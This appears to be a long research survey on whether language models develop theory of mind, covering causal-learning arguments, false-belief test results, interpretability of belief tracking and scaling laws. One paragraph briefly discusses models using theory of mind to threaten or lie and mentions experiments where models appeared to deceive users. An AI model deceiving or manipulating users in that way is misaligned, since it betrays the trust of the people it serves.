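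Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, from 1600 to 1836. The chance of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think this is because droughts there led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. So prayer was good evidence that rain was coming but wouldn't have made it more likely.

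The same mistake is easy to make about people. Suppose half of all quarrels are minor and half are serious. People apologise after 80% of minor quarrels and 20% of serious ones. Whether or not they apologise, they are forgiven after 90% of minor quarrels and 30% of serious ones. People who apologise will then be forgiven 78% of the time, and people who don't will be forgiven only 42% of the time. Someone who saw only these last two figures might conclude that apologies work. But if everyone had to apologise, the overall rate of forgiveness would stay at 60%.

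Tiehen argues that a language model learns only associations, and that a learner can never work out what causes what from associations alone. Other researchers have proved a version of the claim about causes. A learner therefore has to start with some causal assumptions, which Tiehen thinks ordinary language models lack. If theory of mind is a causal theory, with principles such as "fear makes people run away", then by this argument language models can't have one.

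One reply is that stories tend to mention how serious a quarrel was, as well as whether someone apologized and was forgiven. A reader who compares only minor quarrels will find that people are forgiven 90% of the time whether or not they apologize. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models learn in much this way. Their training text describes similar situations that differ in a few details, so they can learn which details change what comes next, as scientists do when they vary one circumstance at a time. This method requires enough variety in the text, and it can still fail if writers never mention the detail that matters.

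Text also contains reports of interventions. A novelist might describe a father forcing his son to apologise and how little it helped. Psychologists publish experiments in which they changed one thing and measured the effect. Readers of these reports can learn the effects of interventions they didn't make. People learn much of what they know about causes this way. Pearl's point that associations between events don't determine causes doesn't show that reports of experiments are useless to someone who can only read them.

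Guerzhoy classes Pearl's objection as a claim about learnability, since Pearl doesn't argue that a neural network can't represent causal knowledge. To turn the objection into a bound on what networks can learn, someone would have to prove that they can't gain causal knowledge by training on real text, which includes explanations of causes and descriptions of experiments.

Tiehen's own conclusion is mostly about how language models produce their answers. He accepts that they do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, and suggests they do so by learning how words such as "belief" and "pain" are used. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible as the word "crying", whereas a child has to infer Joanna's pain from her tears. He also imagines a chatbot that writes prayers exactly when a person would, and says it still wouldn't be praying. He may be right, but a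 chatbot that behaves just like a person would also predict people as well as a person does.

Tiehen makes one argument from behaviour. He says a model with theory of mind should constantly use it to get what it wants, through threats, pleas or lies, and he finds the evidence that models do this unimpressive. But a model could have the ability without goals that call for using it, and developers train models not to threaten or deceive people. Tiehen acknowledges that experiments in which models appeared to deceive their users are relevant.

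A lack of causal knowledge would affect performance if it made models worse at predicting the effects of unfamiliar actions, such as what Maria would do if Tom gave her one of his unopened letters to look after. Experiments could measure whether models are worse at such predictions. Causal knowledge is most likely to be missing in base models, because further training lets a model act and learn from the consequences.

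### What people don't write down

Writers leave out what they expect readers to know. People seldom say that a dog has four legs, for example, because nearly all dogs do. Bender and Koller mention this as an example of how word frequencies can misrepresent the world. Few stories state that people expect to find their things where they left them, though a model can learn this from where characters look for them. An omission is a bigger problem when nothing else in the text depends on what the writer left out.

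Text also can't give a reader the experiences it describes, such as grief. If people understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, someone who has lost a parent can draw on memories that no book contains. This would give people a lasting advantage in prediction only if those memories revealed something about how grieving people behave that written accounts don't, and nobody has shown that they do. People who have never been bereaved also have to rely mostly on what others say and do.

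Text has advantages too. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, notes that a very low-quality 30-second video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The novel leaves out most of what a camera would record but includes what readers care about, such as who is in love with whom. Rothschild argues that this compression makes reasoning about many subjects feasible. It also lets a novel state what a character is thinking, which a video can show only through the character's face, voice and actions.

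Images and sound add most to text when the evidence is in how something happens, such as the tone of a person's answer. Many newer models also learn from images and recordings, so limits on what text can convey don't necessarily apply to them.

A participant in a conversation can choose what to ask, which is impossible with a recording. Suppose Tom asks Maria why she didn't tell him about the letter. There is an 80% chance that she will explain what was in it if she was protecting him, and a 20% chance if she was hiding something. Even if her earlier words told him nothing, her response lets him judge her motive correctly 80% of the time instead of 60%. A language model talking to Maria could ask the same question.

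Learning to ask good questions may be harder from text alone. Bender and Koller cite evidence that young children learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing, and that Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it. These findings are about children and don't show what every learner needs. But a base model learns only from other people's conversations, so it never practices asking questions to find out something it doesn't know. Reinforcement learning can give a model that practice, as long as whoever answers responds the way people do.

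## How models do on tests of theory of mind

No theorem about text shows how well an actual model understands people. Psychologists already had tests of this ability in children, and in early 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that language models could pass some of them.

### Forty false-belief stories

*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes Kosinski's test, which had 40 stories. In 20 of them, someone moves an object while another character is away, as Anne does with Sally's marble. In the other 20, a container has a misleading label, and the model has to predict what a character who reads the label will think is inside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that a research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote the stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them.

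*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 93% on tests of theory of mind, about the level of a nine-year-old child. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged by itself from training on language.

In reply, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories in ways that ought to change the answers. In one of the originals, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it correctly preferred "chocolate". In each of Ullman's versions, Sam has no reason to believe the label:

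| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Similar changes to a story about a cat also produced errors. In the story, Mark moves the cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket, but it gave the same answer, with a probability of 99%, for Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

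Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. A program that gets many simple problems like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 right but fails completely at 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply.

The altered stories weren't perfect tests either. The one about the transparent bag had a second ending, about what Sam loves eating, for which GPT-3.5 preferred the correct answer, "popcorn", by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported an error for this ending too, but later traced it to an extra space before one of the sentences. According to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories. Pi and colleagues found that many of the models' errors had little to do with beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the models often failed to infer that someone looking at a transparent bag can see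 what is in it, and that stating this explicitly corrected many of the answers.

The final version of Kosinski's study, published in 2024, addressed much of Ullman's criticism. For each false-belief story, Kosinski added three in which the character knows the truth, for example because the container is open, then added reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to earn a point, which a program that always answers according to the label can't do. GPT-3.5's score fell to 20% on this test. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to the performance of six-year-olds.

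### Comparisons with adults

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and other models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know, but tended not to state a definite conclusion.

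Strachan's group also gave people altered stories like Ullman's. People too did worse on these than on the originals, though not nearly as badly as the models. Ullman had assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes trivial.

Many of the tests in Strachan's study came from earlier publications, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new questions. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on those questions.

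Winnie Street and colleagues tested understanding of beliefs nested up to six levels deep by asking whether statements about short stories were true or false. GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them at the sixth level, which seems far beyond the two levels that adults handle comfortably. But guessing would get about half of the answers right, and a model could also benefit from the shortcuts that Wilson and colleagues found in earlier questions about nested beliefs. Wilson's own stories would be a stricter comparison.

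### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

A model can't have seen the answers to new questions, but only until someone publishes them. Researchers publish an example that a commercial model gets wrong, the developer trains the model on it, and the model does better on the next round of tests. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". The model may have learned only the published examples. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models with openly available parameters, because those parameters don't change between tests.

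A model can also get an unfamiliar story right without following anyone's beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this shortcut.

A wrong answer also doesn't always mean that a model is bad at theory of mind. Researchers usually make a test harder by adding characters, events or unfamiliar objects, so a model may fail because it lost track of the plot. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how people do on the same questions instead of assuming that people get them all right.

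One interpretation is that most of the positive findings compare models' answers with people's, while most of the negative ones test whether models arrive at those answers as people do. Both kinds of findings can be correct. Even when only the answers matter, knowing how a model arrives at them helps predict how it will handle untested situations. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) finds that models' false-belief answers depend heavily on a general mechanism for tracking differences between a representation and the facts.

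### From a belief to an action

Much of the testing in 2026 measured whether models can use what they know about someone's beliefs. Suppose a sealed carton of milk has gone sour, and a shopper puts it in her basket. In a test called SimpleToM, models answer three kinds of question about stories like this: whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what she will do next, and whether what she did was reasonable.

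Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave this test to three fairly small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model was therefore making a consistent mistake, predicting that characters would act on facts that its own answers about mental states implied they didn't know.

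Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, so at least some of the failure came from not using the belief, rather than from being unable to use it. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Across the three models, it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM, but on OpenToM it was at most 9 points and slightly reversed for one model.

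Newer models don't always do better. In *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored 49.7% on a selection of SimpleToM questions of all three kinds, about the 50% expected from coin tosses. It averaged 70.9% over nine older tests, slightly less than the 71.6% of a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. The models had to reply with only the label of an answer, so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Since GPT-5.6-Luna is about three years newer, the result probably reflects this format and these old questions more than how much models have improved.

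*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates working out a partner's beliefs from acting on them in a household task. One of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 27 billion parameters, had a success rate of 55%, which rose to 75% when it was told what its partner believed. Working out the beliefs was therefore only part of its difficulty. A smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, correctly answered every question about the beliefs it had been given but completed only 20% of the tasks.

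### Partners who know different things

The tasks in *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) are harder because several characters have to cooperate in a simulated house. Each character can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. One character might need to realise that a partner doesn't know which cabinet to use, and tell the partner in time. The researchers kept only tasks that models could complete when every character knew everything, so that failures wouldn't just reflect trouble with moving around or handling objects.

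On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models, which included GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three of its attempts. Yet they correctly answered 45% of the questions about what their partners knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often say what others know but can't reliably act on it. They examined 40 failures by hand and found that 37 involved this problem. In one, only one character knew which table to use. It first messaged someone it couldn't reach, then sent an irrelevant fact to the partner it could reach.

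But the selection of tasks explains part of the gap. A program wrote new tasks by following examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4 or two other models had failed made up 90% of the examples for the harder half and 80% for the standard half. On the standard tasks, the seven models succeeded in 19% of single attempts and answered 19% of the questions about knowledge correctly, so on average there was no gap. Gemini Pro did better on the standard tasks (39%) than on the questions (28%).

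The main results also include no human scores. Juneja and colleagues left out tasks with deeper nesting because people find those hard to coordinate too, but a group of strangers limited to a few messages each might fail many of the remaining tasks.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination with a single choice. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they pick the same word without communicating.

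The best choice depends on whether the players know each other's jobs. If both do, "stitches" suits them both. If the tailor knows the surgeon's job but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, they should both choose "scalpel", because the surgeon can't guess that "fabric" matters to anyone. If neither knows the other's job, Rocca and colleagues expect them to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either job.

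Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the 13 other models, many of them small, did so in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew. They often chose a word that made sense only to someone who knew both jobs. When neither player knew, even Gemini did poorly unless the instructions told it to think about what the other player knew.

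That last version might be hard for people too. The tailor sees two words that have little to do with tailoring, "scalpel" and "bicycle", and has to guess that "scalpel" is there because of the other player's job. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested pairs of people, and they used only 10 sets of words, so it's unclear whether Gemini does worse than people would. Gemini may also succeed more easily with a copy of itself than with a person, whose associations may be different.

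### Playing against an opponent who adapts

Economic games allow a direct comparison of people and models, because both can play against the same opponent. In one game from *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. A computer program plays the employer and adapts to the employee's choices. To play well, the employee has to anticipate how each choice will change the employer's expectations.

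The 67 human players earned an average of 0.55 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.53, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1, an older model, earned 0.37 and shirked in 95% of rounds. When prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing, it earned 0.56.

GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, so the instruction may have made it think about the employer's mind. But the same instruction raised a DeepSeek model's earnings from 0.36 to 0.50, although that model's predictions were no better than chance. Without the instruction, the DeepSeek model had made almost the same choice every round, so it may have gained mostly from becoming less predictable.

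The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two levels deep. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose as the programs reasoned more deeply, while people's scores fell. But people had only three seconds for each move, whereas GPT-5 could reason before it answered. The programs also followed fixed formulas, so a model good at finding patterns in sequences might do well without being equally good at anticipating a human opponent.

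### Bringing about a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs without talking to them. To make Tom think his letter is in the drawer when it is in Maria's coat, a model might send Tom into the room, put the letter in the drawer, send him out and then move the letter to the coat. Some tasks required the model to create a belief about another character's belief, or several beliefs at once. The 600 tasks placed each of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

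The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed, so they could compare answering with acting. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, the results were:

| Model | Brought about every belief | Answered every question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
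| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Three of the models answered much better than they acted, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. It brought about the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it got at least one of the questions wrong. So not all language models have this gap between answering and acting. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that its training to act as an agent may have helped.

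People scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This is some of the best evidence that a model can do better than people at a task that requires planning around what others will see and believe. The result is still narrow, because the characters always did as they were told and nobody in the stories had a reason to want anyone to believe anything.

People may also be able to score higher than they did here. Slater and colleagues recruited 40 people online, after screening out anyone who failed two basic tasks, and paid them about £9 an hour to do 15 tasks each. Bonuses, more time and some help might have raised their scores, as they did in Wilson's experiment on nested beliefs. But the people had a visual interface that let them drag characters and objects around, while the models had only text.

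GPT-5's success rate also varied more across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 for people. The name of a room shouldn't affect what Tom believes. Slater and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words, and less on one general ability, than people do.

### Failures that remain

The failures Ullman found now look mostly like a problem of older models, since GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks under rules that included similar alterations. In many of the remaining failures, the model doesn't take someone else's perspective into account unless prompted. Llama had to be reminded what a character knew, GPT-4.1 had to be told to predict its opponent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to be told to think about what its partner knew.

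Models show a similar pattern on tests that use images. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models on the Director Task, in which someone asks the player for an object but can't see everything the player sees. Without chain of thought, the models wrongly relied on their own view in 78% of trials, a result closer to children's than to adults'. Chain of thought corrected this in several models, but not all.

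A failure that disappears when a model writes out its reasoning doesn't limit models that normally write it out. It could still matter in a fast conversation, where a model may have to answer at once. People make this kind of mistake too, and often have to remind themselves that others don't know what they know.

Uneven performance may be the more lasting problem. Zhang and colleagues also showed the models animations of triangles, in which adults typically see intentions such as teasing. Most models attributed less intention to the triangles than adults do. The model closest to adults on the Director Task wasn't close to them on the triangles, and the model closest on the triangles performed like a child on the Director Task. A model that matches people on one test of theory of mind may therefore be well below them on another, and a single overall score can hide the difference.

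Most of these studies were done before stronger models were released, so their results are limited evidence about the best systems. The failures also can't establish a limit on what language models can learn. GPT-3.5's mistakes on the bag of popcorn problems were a poor guide to what the next model could do, though they looked fundamental to some researchers in 2023.

### What the scores say about base models

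Nearly all the models in these studies were trained further after learning to predict the next token. Even the version of GPT-3.5 in Kosinski's first study had learned from people's ratings of its answers. The results are therefore evidence about the systems people use, but much weaker evidence about what a model can learn from predicting text alone.

Training beyond next-token prediction may account for some of the success. In a study that Hu and colleagues describe, van Duijn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions could outperform children aged seven to ten on advanced tests. They suggested that this training helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which requires paying attention to what the other person needs to know. Some older models in Kosinski's final study had only next-token training and solved none of the tasks, but they were also weaker in most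 other ways.

Further training can also hide an ability. GPT-4's caution in answering questions about faux pas may have come from training it not to make claims without enough evidence. A base model has a different disadvantage, because it might continue a question with another question instead of an answer.

Kosinski and Ullman's method avoids that problem because it compares only the probabilities of two continuations, such as "popcorn" and "chocolate". Researchers could use it to test a model on the same new stories before and after its further training, and see how much of the ability it had before that training.

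## What has been found inside models about belief tracking

A model could pass a theory-of-mind test without tracking what each character believes. Researchers can check this in open-weight models by recording every number the network computes while it reads a story. Their experiments help test one premise of the story argument, that training produces a way to track mental states rather than a shortcut. Outsiders can't inspect the strongest commercial models this way, so the evidence comes from smaller or older ones.

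### Reading a belief and changing it

As a model reads, each layer produces lists of numbers for every token, called activations. To look for a belief in them, researchers run the model on many stories, label each one by whether Tom thinks the letter is in the drawer, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. The usual choice is a linear classifier:

P(Tom thinks it is in the drawer) = σ(w · x + b)

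Here *x* is a list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a probability. If the classifier is right about new stories, the activations contain information about Tom's belief.

The model may still not use that information. Activations carry traces of many features of the text, such as whether the words "did not see" occurred, and a classifier could pick up a trace that doesn't affect the answer. The classifier could also succeed partly because it has so many numbers to work with. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) used control tasks to rule out this explanation in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*.

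The second method is to change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. Suppose researchers take a few activations from the model's processing of a story in which Tom thinks the letter is in the drawer, and copy them into its processing of a story in which he knows it is in Maria's pocket. If the model's answer changes from "pocket" to "drawer", those activations affect the answer. This is stronger evidence, because changing a by-product that the model doesn't use would make no difference. Researchers usually also try random changes of the same size, since a large enough disturbance could alter any answer.

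The two methods can give different results. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that makes recommendations based on its beliefs about four features. A classifier could read these beliefs in the model's upper layers, but changing them there didn't change the recommendations. Changing them in lower layers did, but only when the changes were made across several layers and tokens at once. A failed intervention is therefore also weak evidence, because the information may be spread across layers and tokens.

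### Two views of the same milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, which a coworker then swaps for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" followed each story, and the researchers trained classifiers to read from each attention head whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

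Many heads carried information about the truth. Most were no better than chance for Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers gave more than 80% accuracy, and some heads carried information about both the truth and her belief. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that representations of the true state are fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs change with the wording of the prompt, even when the wording shouldn't matter.

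Zhu and colleagues then pushed Mistral's activations in the direction that stands for "Noor believes this, and it is false". The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 31% to 58%, compared with 32% after a push in a random direction. The direction was learned from questions about beliefs, but pushing along it also raised the share for questions about what characters would do, from 26% to 33%.

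The results were weaker for a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Pushing its activations raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 73% to 63%, and the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed (37% to 38%). The push mostly made the model favour the outdated answer. This shows that the activations affect the model's answers, but not that the model had a good grasp of who knew what.

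### Following a story through the lookbacks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further and tried to work out the whole computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. All their stories follow one template. In a version with familiar names, Maria and Tom work in a restaurant and can't see what the other is doing. Maria fills a bottle with beer, and then Tom fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Tom believes the cup contains.

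1. The model labels things by their order. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Maria" and "bottle" carry labels for the first character and first object, and those at "Tom" and "cup" carry labels for the second.
2. Copies of these labels reach the drinks. By layers 33 to 38, "coffee" carries "second character" and "second object", next to a label of its own, "second drink".
3. When the question arrives, the model copies the labels for Tom and the cup to the last token of the prompt.
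4. Attention at that last token finds the drink with matching labels and brings back its label, "second drink". The word "coffee" hasn't been retrieved yet.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention finds the token with the label "second drink" and brings back "coffee", which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. Such labels are useful because a model processes the story before the question. It can leave each fact where it is and retrieve it later.

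The best evidence is an experiment that makes the model give a wrong answer that would otherwise be hard to explain. In a second story, Tom comes first and fills his cup with tea, and Maria then fills her bottle with water, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from such a story into the original one. If those activations already contained the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first drink", the model should look that up in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. With activations from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". With activations from after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 test cases.

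The questions so far require only a record of who filled what. Whether Tom can see Maria matters when the question is what he believes the *bottle* contains. Under the instructions, the right answer is "unknown" if he couldn't have seen it, and "beer" if the story adds that he can observe Maria's actions. The model gives the added sentence its own label, and between layers 24 and 31 later tokens attend to it and retrieve information about Maria, probably her order label. When the researchers copied in activations from a story where one character could see the other, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

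Because the stories had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what this last lookback retrieves. They also used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. A character in these stories may not know what is in a bottle, but that isn't a false belief like Sally's about her marble. However, they report finding the mechanism in two other models and with stories from the collection that Noor's story comes from, which does include false beliefs.

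### Base models and the cup that Anna thinks is blue

All these models had further training after next-token prediction. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) also examines base models, so it is more relevant to what predicting text can teach. A typical prompt states that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

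In models from three families, Steele and colleagues found that one part of the activations holds a colour, and another part, at the end of the question, selects between the colour Anna believes and the real one. Changing the first part altered answers about reality roughly 90% as effectively as answers about Anna's belief, so it doesn't determine which of the two the colour is. Changing the second part switched the answer from one to the other in every test. Removing the part that selects beliefs from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy about what characters believed from 96% to zero, while removing the part that selects reality left those answers almost unchanged.

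Their study also shows how a classifier can mislead people about where in a model a computation happens. In one Qwen model, a classifier using the activations at the colour word distinguished perfectly between colours that were beliefs and colours that were facts. But the part of those activations that controlled the answer did not encode this distinction.

In other prompts the model had to infer what colour Carol believed a cup was. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer in about 99% of cases, and the model represented the inferred colour in largely the same part of its activations as a stated one. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved this task reliably, and three with 3 billion didn't. Next-token training can therefore produce a mechanism that separates beliefs from facts, at least for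 one-sentence beliefs about colours.

### The same mechanism for photographs

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the mechanism is specific to minds. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner moves it after she leaves. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. A third task uses Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values when the original changes.

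In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, attention heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and heads in layers 36 to 46 then retrieved the answer. The earlier heads were largely the same in all three tasks. The pattern of their effects on beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. An intervention calculated from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one calculated from beliefs.

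Human brains seem to be more specialised. In brain scans, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, and researchers usually take this to mean that people have machinery for thinking about minds. A general mechanism can give equally good answers when the only question is whether someone's information is out of date, but it may not be enough when two characters are mistaken in different ways, or when someone learns the truth and then hears a lie. Sahin and colleagues haven't tested those cases, and their results don't rule out that the models also have parts that deal only with beliefs.

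### What appears first during training

The developers of the open model families OLMo 2 and Pythia published copies of their models saved at many points during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave these copies 192 short passages based on 12 stories. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he watches. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave "garage" and "fridge" after "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". They also asked about plain facts, such as where the wine was at the end.

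The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model generally learned where an object was and who had moved it before it improved at predicting where someone with a false belief would look, and it generally remained better at tracking the facts. One would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events.

Neither model size nor the amount of training data was enough alone. The Pythia models trained on 299 billion tokens and stayed around chance, even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, saw 4 trillion tokens and also did not improve. The 7-billion and 13-billion models, which saw about 4 and 5 trillion, did improve, mostly late in training. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) used the same stories and found that OLMo 2 did well on a grammar test after less than 1% of its training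 text, but first beat chance on false beliefs after about 12.5%. That is roughly 500 billion tokens or more, which exceeds the total the Pythia models trained on.

Reporting a belief that the text states is much easier. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a system of AI agents designed and ran experiments on Pythia-1B. After reading that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model only has to repeat this when asked what James believes. It learned to do so within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. It took longer to learn to ignore James's belief when asked where the final really is.

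Rivière and colleagues didn't compare these changes with the loss, but the Pythia-1B experiments suggest that belief tracking can change a lot while the loss barely changes. Switching off a single attention head cut the model's accuracy about stated beliefs from 86% to 34%. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 7.96 to 8.05, or about 0.011 nats per token, and some of that increase probably comes from losing the head's other functions. Loss typically falls steeply early in training and then more and more slowly, so an ability that emerges after hundreds of billions of tokens appears while the loss is barely changing, as one would expect if few tokens depend on it.

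### Mistakes that people rarely make

The same stories exposed an odd weakness. These are Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at the end of its next-token training:

| How the passage ends | Correct when David was away | Correct when David watched |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 94% | 19% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 54% | 90% |

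Even when David has watched Marta move the wine to the fridge, the word "thinks" is enough to make the model predict the garage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this comes from how people write. Someone who knows that David is right would normally write "David knows", so "thinks" suggests that he is wrong. This affects people too, but much less. An intervention in a further-trained OLMo 2 model supports this explanation. The researchers took the difference between the activations for the "thinks" and "goes to get" endings and added it to passages with "goes to get". Accuracy rose when David had been away and fell when he had watched.

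The word "thinks" also affected answers about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so she can't be wrong about where it is, but after "Marta thinks" the 13-billion-parameter model still favoured the old location. Its answers about her depended on whether David had been watching. It was bad at naming the person who had first put the wine in the garage, though it could often predict what that person believed. Rivière and colleagues suspect that these results reflect a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than one unified ability.

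Models do worse on more varied stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a study by Melanie Sclar and others in which a program generated stories with characters who come and go, talk and move objects, and searched for the ones that models got wrong. On those stories, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. The scores are lower than they would be on typical stories because the program searched for failures, and both models are now old. But Llama-3.1-70B is closely related to the model in which Prakash's group found the lookbacks, so a mechanism that works for two characters in a restaurant may fail in a busier plot. Nobody has shown which step goes wrong, and Sahin and colleagues have yet to test whether the heads they identified still control the answers in stories like these.

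## What scaling shows about how far the learning goes

A model that loses track of a busy plot may have reached a limit of this kind of model, or it may be too small or have trained on too little text. Researchers study such questions with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's loss or score to its size, training data or computing power. Because a scaling law summarises measurements, it can show whether a skill has improved steadily so far and roughly how much more training the next improvement might take, but it can't prove that anything is impossible.

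### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the entropy floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. DeepMind then built a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that kind, the formula gives

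1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

Later work changed these numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula didn't fit them well. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded one exponent too much. The original paper also gave margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

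L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

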